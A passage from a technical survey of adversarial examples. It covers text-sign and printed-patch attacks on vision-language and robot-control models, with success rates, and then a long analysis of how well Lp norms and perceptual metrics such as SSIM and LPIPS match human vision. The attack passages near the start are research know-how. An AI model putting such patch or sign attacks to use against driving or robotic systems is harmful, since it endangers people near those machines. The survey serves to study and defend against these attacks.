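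The attack depends on the model being able to read the sign. At one metre, the signs worked 81% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but at five metres they worked only 5% to 36% of the time. Success rates fell from 67% to 99% when the sign was viewed straight on to 3% to 31% at 60°. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewpoint, but their figures support this only up to about 20°. A bigger sign would presumably work from farther away. An approaching vehicle also helps the attacker, because the text looks larger as the vehicle gets closer, until the model can read it.

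Defences can target the text directly. Samarakoon and colleagues found that software that covers all writing in the picture reduced the attack's success rate to zero on all three models. It would also prevent a robot from reading a medicine label or a shelf number. Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene reduced the rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. A second, separate check of the plan reduced it to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

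Patterns without readable text can also mislead vision-language models. In *PhysPatch* (2025), a patch in a driving scene made GPT-4o report a stop sign that was not there, though the real-world evidence is a single case. Covering up text would not stop this kind of attack.

### Patches against robot arms

A vision-language-action model converts camera images and a written task directly into movements. Each movement changes the next image, so a small error can grow, or the model can correct it when later images show the arm off course. It therefore makes sense for each trial to cover the whole task.

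Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA, an openly available model, on a real robot arm. The attacker could use some of the model's internal information but saw only the beginning of a task, and then had to leave one fixed patch in place. The team optimised the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the task and to push the arm towards sharp changes of direction. They printed it 18 centimetres wide, mounted it on a stiff support facing the camera and ran each task 50 times with and without it.

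| Task | Success without patch (%) | Success with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72 | 12 |
| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58 | 8 |

The drop is far too large to be chance, but the team did not run the real tasks with an ordinary printed card in the same place. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes that control on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch, and 100% with patches optimised using full access to the model. Patches optimised without full access led to failure rates between 79.3% and 86.0%. Since even an ordinary patch increased failures in simulation, some of the drop on the real arm may come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

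In simulation, an older attack often pushed the arm off its path only briefly before the model brought it back. Short tasks with little room to move were harder to disrupt, because the model could correct small errors before they added up. Blurring or compressing the camera image lowered the new attack's average success only from 81.0% to about 80%.

Making a robot do a particular wrong thing is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested a printed patch meant to make a robot arm pick up a watch when it was told to pick up a toy bee. The method used to design the patch keeps updating its target movements as the patch changes the arm's path, instead of relying on the path of an undisturbed robot. It succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an earlier method. This only weakly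 suggests that the new method is better, because two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a simpler targeted attack on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When a printed patch came into view, the arm moved to a position chosen by the attacker and stayed there. It resumed the task when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch came back. This shows that the patch caused the stop, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate.

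There is less physical evidence for attacks made without access to the robot's model. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that a single patch transferred across five robot control models in tests of whole tasks. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), patches made a real robot fail in all three trials, each with the patch in a different place. The paper suggests that transfer to real robots is generally harder than in simulation, because smoothing the arm's path and mechanical redundancy partly compensate for bad decisions. Three trials are too few to measure how often that compensation would prevent a failure.

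## Where Lp norms and human judgement disagree

Suppose an attacker changes every colour value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by exactly 8 of 255 levels, and no value hits the top or bottom of its range. The attacker could do this in at least three ways:

- Raise every value, which brightens the whole photograph slightly.
- Raise and lower alternate pixels, which lays a fine checkerboard over it.
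- Raise or lower each value according to the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, which adds an irregular grain.

The brightening, the checkerboard and the grain are the same size in L0, L1, L2 and L∞, but they look different. The brightening could be mistaken for a slightly longer exposure. The checkerboard looks like a texture up close but fades with distance, as neighbouring changes cancel out. The grain, the only one designed to fool a model, is most visible in smooth areas such as sky.

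An $L_p$ norm takes the absolute value of each change, which discards the sign, and then adds up the results, which discards the position. All $2^{150{,}528}$ patterns of +8 and −8 therefore have the same size, whatever the value of $p$.

### Too strict and too loose

A size limit can fail by excluding pictures that look like the original or by admitting pictures that don't. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), who had earlier worked on the eyeglass attack, argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that Lp norms fail in both ways, so a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a picture to look like the original.

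Small movements show that two images can look alike without being close in an Lp norm. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. This is the largest change possible in any Lp norm, but a person sees the same stripes. Sharif and colleagues measured a similar effect in two 32 by 32 photographs that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated, causing a network to mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In both photographs, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

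A defence built around a norm can miss such changes completely. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), models hardened against L∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts. For the same reason, a norm is of little use for comparing two photographs of a physical object unless the camera did not move at all between them.

To show that a small norm isn't sufficient either, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with a total of 399 participants. Each participant sorted 25 small pictures into ten categories and saw only one kind of picture: unaltered, altered to fool a network, or altered to fool both the network and people. The L0 study used handwritten digits, and a team member edited the third kind by hand. The other two studies used colour thumbnails of animals and vehicles. The figures are the participants' average accuracy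 in per cent.

| Norm and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2, 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L∞, 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

For the L2 and L∞ norms, nearly the same attack produced the images in the last two columns. The program steered one set towards high structural similarity to the original and the other towards low similarity. Structural similarity is a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The size of the change was the same in both sets, so the arrangement of the change accounts for the gap of 32 points in L2 and 43 in L∞.

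Participants were sure of their wrong answers about the edited digits, averaging 4.19 on a five-point confidence scale, so they probably saw a different digit. Their confidence fell to about 3 on the colour thumbnails, so many of those pictures were probably just hard to make out.

These were large changes. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25 levels, three times the 8 levels now usual for such thumbnails, and an L2 distance of 6 is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels per value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, but might also rule out attacks that fool only the network. They argue that the limit alone doesn't prevent an attack from changing what people see, but they don't claim that published adversarial examples are visible.

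### When people first notice a change

A person usually notices that a picture has changed long before they would give it a different label. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, therefore measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. Participants started from a 299 × 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they saw a difference. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation. The analysis included the 42 of 68 enrolled participants who passed all four attention checks.

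If some norm matched human vision, every just noticeable change to a given photograph would have the same size in that norm. Sen and colleagues found a way to test all values of $p$ at once. If a perturbation changes $s$ values by $a$ levels each, then

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two perturbations that change the same number of values should therefore become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. In the cat photograph, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 levels when they were around the eyes. In the panda photograph, the median was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values, but 31 for all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, so no choice of $p$ matches what participants noticed.

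The results for the panda also conflict with every Lp norm. People noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Changing more values by the same amount never makes an Lp norm smaller, so if such a norm matched perception, people would have noticed the change to the whole picture at least as early. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge stood out against the black and white animal.

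The measurements most comparable to the three ±8 patterns come from the macaw picture. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, participants noticed a PGD pattern at a median L2 norm of about 1,049. When the program instead changed every value by the same amount, lightening dark values and darkening light ones, the median was about 4,402. Across the picture's 268,203 values, these norms correspond to root-mean-square changes of roughly 2 and 8.5 levels.

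Three alternatives to norms failed the same test:

- Structural similarity.
- Earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one picture's distribution of pixel values into the other's.
- The distance between the two pictures in the last hidden layer of Inception v3.

For the macaw, just noticeable PGD patterns had a median distance of 13.6 in the network's hidden layer, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. The gap isn't surprising, because Sen and colleagues had computed the PGD patterns to disturb that same network. Any measure built from a network's features could mislead in this way, since an attack can change the features much more than it changes the picture's appearance.

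Of all the measures, the norm with $p = 3$ came closest to giving just noticeable changes the same size. This is weak support for using it, because the ranking depends on which ten perturbations and three photographs the experiment included, and the sizes still varied a lot. Participants could also look back at the original at any time, which an inspector in a real system often can't do.

### Changing the picture but not the model's answer

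If an Lp limit allows a picture to be changed enough that people would label it differently, a model that never changes its answer within the limit must get the changed picture wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) turns this into an invariance attack. The attacker changes a picture within the limit so that people give it a new label but the model keeps the old one, which is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example.

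The simplest vulnerable model labels every picture a cat. No perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly stable, but it is useless as a classifier. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white. Most pixels in these digits are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely affects the rounding. But an attacker can add grey strokes, with pixel values just below 0.5, that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader. Rounding erases the strokes, so the model still classifies the image as a 1.

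The trade-off behind these attacks depends on the smallest perturbation that gives a picture $x$ a new true label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert \delta \rVert : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a different label}\}$$

Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters what a picture shows. A larger but harmless change may still fool a model that is stable only below $\varepsilon^*$. If the model is also stable at $\varepsilon^*$ and above, it keeps the old label on a picture that now shows something else. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a tennis ball. A nearly imperceptible perturbation had an L2 norm of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry had a norm of only 23.2. Any L2 bound large enough to include the harmless change therefore also includes the strawberry.

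Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance without this problem would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Their condition is that every picture with the same label as $x$ must be closer to $x$ than any picture with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify every picture correctly by keeping one labelled example per category and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example. But the condition also requires any two photographs of cats to be closer to each other than either is to any photograph of a dog, even if the two cats look nothing alike. A distance meant to predict whether people notice a change doesn't have to satisfy this condition, so the proof doesn't rule out better measures of visibility.

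L∞ had looked like the safest norm for digits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched for the closest pairs of digits from different classes and found a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 3.21. Moving each of a digit's 784 pixels up or down by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4 if no values are clipped, so an L2 limit that allows this noise also allows the 7 to become the 9. An L∞ limit of 0.3 allows the noise but not the change from 7 to 9, because the two digits are 0.996 apart in that norm.

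But people see a different digit well before a pixel has changed fully from black to white. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that finds a digit of another class that resembles the original after small rotations, shifts and changes of size, then alters the original to look as much like that digit as the perturbation limit allows. They showed the results to 40 people, mixed with unaltered digits. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the viewers gave the altered digit the same new label.

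Each row of the next table gives the success rate for 100 digits. The last three columns show how often each model agreed with people about the digits that people had relabelled. All values are percentages. Binary-ABS is a robust model that rounds pixels to black or white, and the PGD model was adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

| Change | People give a new label | Undefended model agrees | Binary-ABS agrees | PGD model agrees |
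|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55 | 80 | 47 | 56 |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37 | 51 | 8 | 16 |

The undefended network did best in every row. The middle row is the fairest comparison for the PGD model because the other two fall outside its training budget. Each agreement rate is based on only a few dozen digits, but further tests by Tramèr and colleagues support this result. The larger the training budget, the less often the model agreed with people.

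The program's attacks were also weak. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within an L∞ limit of 0.4, people gave 88% of them a new label. One of the models tested has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the standard test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits, this model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the change. The limit of 0.4 is also close to 0.5, at which an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

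Ordinary test scores don't show the problem, because the test digits are centred and cleaned up. The number of bright pixels has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but among such digits it is a fairly good clue, and it remains useful after large L∞ changes. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the models' labels match people's more often, but models trained against large L∞ changes still did worse than an undefended one.

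There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks at the usual 8/255 on one robust classifier "not infrequently" changed what people would see as well, but this is an informal observation, not a measured rate.

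A related attack makes a picture unrecognisable instead of giving it a new meaning. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed thumbnails by an L2 distance of about 16 while keeping all of the target model's labels correct. A second network, standing in for human viewers, labelled 48.5% of these images correctly, but only about 15% when the change was random noise of the same L2 size. Changes of equal L2 size therefore had very different effects on its accuracy. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the target model, but the pilot was too small to compare the two kinds of change.

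### The case for keeping norms

Sen and colleagues looked at 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Although there are better reasons to use these norms, half of the 27 used them because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that they match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

One is that a norm has an exact definition, so two laboratories that measure the same pair of pictures get the same number. Another is speed, since PGD projects the picture back into the budget after every step. Clipping is enough for L∞, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes, and for L2 the program shrinks a perturbation that has grown too large:

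$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\Big)$$

A distance computed by a neural network has no such shortcut, and each projection may need a search of its own.

Norms also make proofs of robustness possible. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM, an L∞ change of at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by at most $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Some methods compute similar bounds for deep networks, layer by layer. The digit model shows that such a proof is of little use when the budget $\varepsilon$ is too large, which is a reason to choose a smaller budget rather than to give up on proofs.

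Finally, a shared budget lets researchers compare defences, but the result can depend on which budget they choose, and the norm itself gives no reason to prefer one over another. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests a training method that leaves the most informative parts of each picture unperturbed. On photographs of birds, one version labelled 44.0% of attacked pictures correctly at a budget of 1/255, compared with 27.8% for standard adversarial training. At 8/255, the new method did worse than the standard one, with 1.6% correct compared with 4.6%.

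The researchers showed 330 participants 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each one had been altered. Participants mostly missed changes of 1/255, detected changes of 4/255 more often than not, and detected over 80% of those at 8/255. The researchers conclude that attacks with small budgets are the greater danger where a human operator is watching. Four out of five pictures were altered, so anyone who called every picture altered would have scored well, but the low detection rates at small budgets show that participants weren't doing this. Participants had also seen examples beforehand, so they knew what to look for, unlike an ordinary viewer.

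Even a budget chosen this way would hold only for the attack used in the survey. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 pictures from four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so attacks with the same nominal limit differ a lot in how visible they are. All 40 pictures were altered and participants had to pick exactly half, so the alterations in the pictures they didn't pick may still have been visible.

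*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) goes further, arguing that researchers should stop concentrating on small, bounded perturbations because a system should withstand visible changes too. This is a fair objection to treating robustness within a norm as security, but a weaker one to using norms as a test. If a change of 1/255 makes a model mistake one bird for another, the model has a defect, whichever norm is used. Passing the test proves much less, since the model may still fail when the image is rotated slightly. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticism, call robustness within a norm "a useful benchmark task".

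Some recent work uses Lp budgets without claiming that the changes are imperceptible. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, does this with L∞ budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from attacks with no norm limit and found that people easily told them from real ones, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible.

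## Perceptual distances: formulas and learned measures

An Lp norm gives the brightening and the checkerboard the same size because it doesn't depend on where each change falls or in which direction it goes. A perceptual distance uses some of that information to better match what people see. Older perceptual distances are formulas that researchers derived from knowledge of colour and vision. Newer ones compare a neural network's internal representations of the pictures, usually after researchers have fitted the network to many thousands of human judgements.

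### Colour difference

Equal steps in pixel values don't look equally large. The LAB colour space, which Athalye and colleagues used for their 3D objects, tries to correct this. A program converts red, green and blue into three amounts of light, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each divided by its value for white, and computes

$$L = 116\,f(Y) - 16, \qquad a = 500\,[f(X) - f(Y)], \qquad b = 200\,[f(Y) - f(Z)]$$

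where $f$ is the cube root, except for very dark colours. $L$ is lightness from 0 to 100, $a$ runs from green to red and $b$ from blue to yellow. The difference between two colours is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their LAB values.

Adding 8 levels to every channel of a mid-grey pixel (128 in all three channels) gives a LAB distance of 3.1. Adding 8 levels to green alone gives 6.0, because the grey takes on a tint. The second change is never larger than the first under an Lp norm, because it alters fewer values by the same amount.

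LAB is still uneven, especially for strong colours and blues. CIEDE2000 corrects it by splitting the difference into lightness, chroma and hue:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\Big)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

Each $S$ reduces a difference where people are less sensitive to it, and $R_T$ mainly corrects differences between blues. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual interpretation of the result: a value below 1 is imperceptible, 1 to 2 is visible on close examination, 2 to 10 is visible at a glance, and above 10 the colours are clearly different.

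That reading applies to one pair of colours, but comparing two versions of a photograph involves thousands of pairs. Rony and colleagues accumulate the differences over the whole image, so the limit of 1 no longer applies. If all 50,176 pixels of a picture differ by an invisible 0.5, the square root of the summed squares is 112. Averaging keeps the original scale, but a small, obvious mark in a large unchanged picture barely raises the average. Both methods compare each pixel only with its counterpart, so they don't measure the pattern that the changes form.

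### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), from 2004, compares small windows instead of single pixels. For a window $x$ in one picture and the matching window $y$ in the other, it multiplies two factors:

$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1}, \qquad s = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}$$

The averages $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ measure brightness, the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ measure contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is high if the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants prevent division by zero and are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The score for the picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

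The same noise lowers SSIM's $s$ much more in a smooth window than in a busy one, an effect that colour difference misses. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls SSIM a "de facto standard" in image processing. But SSIM requires the two pictures to line up. When one-pixel black and white stripes move sideways by one pixel, the averages stay the same but the covariance becomes negative, and the score is −0.996, almost the lowest possible. In a more natural example from the same paper, SSIM rates a visibly compressed copy of a photograph of grass above a clean photograph of another part of the same lawn, while people prefer the clean one.

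SSIM also penalises brightness changes much more in dark areas than in mid-grey. Raising a dark area from level 10 to 18 reduces the luminance term $l$ to 0.85, while raising mid-grey from 128 to 136 reduces it only to 0.998. In LAB, however, the dark change is slightly smaller, at 2.7 compared with 3.1.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a material, like sand, and measures the least work needed to rearrange one picture into the other:

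$$W(x, y) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = y_j$$

$\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the distance between those pixels. The conditions ensure that the moves turn the first picture into the second. Sen and colleagues' experiment used an earth mover's distance that is a related measure but ignores pixel positions.

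Moving the stripes by one pixel gives a very small distance, because each unit of brightness travels only one pixel. The measure therefore tolerates small movements, which both the norms and SSIM handle badly, but it is weak on slow changes across a large area. Suppose an attacker takes a flat grey picture 224 pixels wide and makes the left half 8 levels darker and the right half 8 levels lighter. One thirty-second of the brightness has to travel 112 pixels on average, for a distance of 3.5. If the same changes are arranged in a checkerboard, the same amount of brightness travels one pixel, for a distance of 0.03. The first distance is 112 times the second, but the changes don't differ in visibility by anything like that factor.

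The two pictures also need the same total brightness. Programs usually scale them to match, which removes any uniform brightening of a flat picture.

### Visibility thresholds and masking

Vision scientists approach the problem from the weakest pattern a person can detect. Sensitivity to contrast depends on how fine the pattern is, measured in cycles (one light and one dark bar) per degree of the visual field. Ding and colleagues trace visibility-based image measures to work by Mannos and Sakrison in the 1970s. The curve associated with that work gives the relative sensitivity at $f$ cycles per degree as

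$$A(f) = 2.6\,(0.0192 + 0.114 f)\, e^{-(0.114 f)^{1.1}}$$

Human contrast sensitivity peaks at about 8 cycles per degree of visual angle and falls steeply for finer patterns. Moving away from a screen makes every pattern finer in these units, so a model of contrast sensitivity needs the viewing distance, which none of the formulas above includes.

The picture itself can also hide a change, an effect called masking. People notice faint noise in a clear sky sooner than in gravel. Watson's model of 1993 splits a picture into small blocks and each block into patterns of different fineness. If $t$ is the threshold for a pattern on a plain background and $c$ is the amount of that pattern already in the block, the threshold rises to

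$$m = \max\big(t,\; |c|^{0.7}\, t^{0.3}\big)$$

If the threshold in a smooth block is 2, a change of 8 is four times the threshold and easy to see. In a block that already contains 20 units of the same pattern, the threshold is about 10, so the same change falls below it. The model combines the ratios from all the blocks and patterns into one number. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) mentions a 2020 distance that adapts Watson's model to tolerate small shifts.

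An attacker wants to know whether anyone will see a change, and models of this type predict that most directly. According to Ding and colleagues, most of these models make strong simplifications, since experimenters measured the visibility thresholds with simple patterns rather than photographs, and the models are less reliable for changes well above the threshold.

### The brightening and the checkerboard

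Take a mid-grey area at level 128. The brightening raises every pixel to 136, and the checkerboard alternates between 136 and 120.

For greys, CIEDE2000 reduces to the lightness difference divided by $S_L$. The LAB lightness is 53.59 at level 128, 56.70 at 136 and 50.43 at 120. The brightening therefore gives 3.12 / 1.06 = 2.95 at every pixel. The checkerboard gives the same value at half the pixels and 3.15 / 1.01 = 3.12 at the rest, for an average of 3.03.

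For SSIM, the brightening changes only the averages:

$$l = \frac{2 \times 128 \times 136 + 6.5}{128^2 + 136^2 + 6.5} = 0.998, \qquad s = 1$$

The checkerboard leaves the average at 128 but adds 8², or 64, to the variance. If the area already has a variance of $\sigma^2$ and its texture is unrelated to the checkerboard, then

$$l = 1, \qquad s = \frac{2\sigma^2 + 58.5}{2\sigma^2 + 64 + 58.5}$$

In a perfectly flat area, this is 58.5 / 122.5, or 0.478. In a textured one with a standard deviation of 30 levels, it is 1,858.5 / 1,922.5, or 0.967.

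| Measure | Brightening | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm, scale from 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| CIEDE2000, average per pixel | 2.95 | 3.03 |
| SSIM in a flat area (1 = identical) | 0.998 | 0.478 |
| SSIM in a textured area | 0.998 | 0.967 |

CIEDE2000 gives the two changes nearly the same score, and both scores fall in the range visible at a glance. SSIM gives them very different scores, and its score for the checkerboard depends on the background, much as masking would predict.

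Whether SSIM is right depends on how far the viewer sits from the screen. If pixels are a quarter of a millimetre wide, a degree covers 42 of them at a distance of 60 centimetres. The checkerboard repeats every 1.4 pixels along the diagonal, or about 30 cycles per degree, where the eye's sensitivity to contrast is 0.19 of its peak. A viewer who can just see a contrast of 0.5% at the best frequency would need about 2.7% to see the checkerboard. Its light and dark squares have a contrast of 13%, so it is clearly visible. At 90 centimetres, the pattern has 45 cycles per degree and the threshold rises to about 16%, so the checkerboard looks like an even grey. The brightening remains at any distance, although a viewer without the original for comparison may not notice it.

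SSIM gives 0.478 at both distances. A program can partly correct this by shrinking the pictures before comparing them. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels removes the checkerboard and leaves the brightening at 8 levels.

### LPIPS and the judgements behind it

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, replaced hand-written formulas with the internal features of an image classifier. Their measure is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS):

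$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \sum_{c} \big(w_{lc}\,(u_{lic} - u'_{lic})\big)^2$$

- $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one.
- $l$ runs over several layers of the network, often five. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger shapes.
- $N_l$ is the number of positions in layer $l$'s grid of features, and $i$ picks one of them.
- $u_{lic}$ is the value of feature $c$ at that position for the original, after the program has scaled the list of all feature values there to length 1. $u'_{lic}$ is the same for the altered picture.
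- $w_{lc}$ is the weight of feature $c$ in layer $l$.

Suppose a layer has two features, with values (3, 4) at some position in the original picture and (4, 3) at the same position in the altered one. Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the altered picture had (6, 8) instead, the contribution would be zero, because scaling removes the overall strength of the response.

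To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected a dataset called BAPPS. They showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original, a method known as two-alternative forced choice. The dataset contains 484,000 judgements, each taking about three seconds. The distortions include noise, blur, compression, small shifts, lightness shifts, checkerboard artefacts and the output of image-processing networks.

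During fitting, a small network $G$ takes the two distances and predicts $h$, the share of people who chose the second version. The program adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-h \log G(d_0, d_1) - (1-h)\log\big(1 - G(d_0, d_1)\big)$$

and sets any negative weight to zero, so that a larger difference in a feature can never bring two pictures closer together.

People disagree in their BAPPS judgements, so a measure can score higher than the human figure. If four of five people choose the same version, a measure that picks it scores 0.8. A randomly chosen person scores only 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average, because that person may belong to the minority. The table gives agreement in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

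| Measure | Artificial distortions | Output of real algorithms | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| L2 | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| HDR-VDP (visibility model) | 67.1 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet features, all weights 1 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet with fitted weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

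LPIPS beats L2 by 6.6 points on average, but the fitted weights account for only 0.9 of them. Most of the gain comes from features that AlexNet learned by classifying photographs, without any training on similarity judgements. An untrained network hardly beats L2, so the network's structure can't explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of AlexNet on the judgements, instead of just the fitted weights, agreement rose to 80.6% on the artificial distortions but fell to 64.3% on the real algorithms, below that of the unmodified network.

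HDR-VDP, which models contrast sensitivity and masking, has the lowest average in the table. This is weak evidence against visibility models, because HDR-VDP is mainly meant to predict whether people can see a difference at all, and most of the distortions are plainly visible.

### DISTS and texture

LPIPS compares features position by position, so it shares SSIM's trouble with grass. Ding and colleagues designed Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS) to tolerate a change from one sample of a texture to another. It applies SSIM's two factors to whole feature maps of the network VGG:

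$$D(x, y) = 1 - \sum_{i,j} \big(\alpha_{ij}\, l(\tilde x_{ij}, \tilde y_{ij}) + \beta_{ij}\, s(\tilde x_{ij}, \tilde y_{ij})\big)$$

Here $\tilde x_{ij}$ is the $j$th feature map in layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. The factor $l$ now compares the average strength of a feature over the whole picture, which is nearly the same for two photographs of the same lawn, while $s$ still compares the feature's arrangement. The raw picture counts as an extra layer, so two different pictures cannot have a distance of zero.

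Ding and colleagues fitted the weights of DISTS to human quality ratings in KADID-10k, a collection of 81 photographs with 25 kinds of distortion at five strengths. At the same time, they minimised the distance between pairs of patches cut from the same texture. They tested the measure by having ten people rank 15 versions of each of ten textures. The rank correlation with these human rankings was 0.91 for DISTS, 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. The gap is very large, though the test set is small and suits the purpose of DISTS.

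On other data, the advantage shrinks or disappears. DISTS agreed with 68.9% of the BAPPS judgements, compared with 69.2% for the VGG version of LPIPS, which, unlike DISTS, was trained on BAPPS. On TID2013, an older set of quality ratings, DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for LPIPS and 0.90 for VSI, a hand-designed formula. Ding and colleagues warn that researchers have reused such sets for so long that recent formulas may be overfitted to them.

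DISTS also can't show where two pictures differ, because it averages over the whole picture. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) points out another difficulty, that the area needed to recognise a texture depends on the texture's scale. The follow-up method calculates separately for each part of a picture how far to treat it as texture.

### DreamSim and whole pictures

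Two photographs can also resemble each other in layout, pose or subject, even if no part of one matches the other closely. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, built a measure for this level of similarity. It runs each picture through three large vision models (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP), joins their outputs into one long list of numbers $f(x)$, and computes

$$D(x, \tilde x) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big)$$

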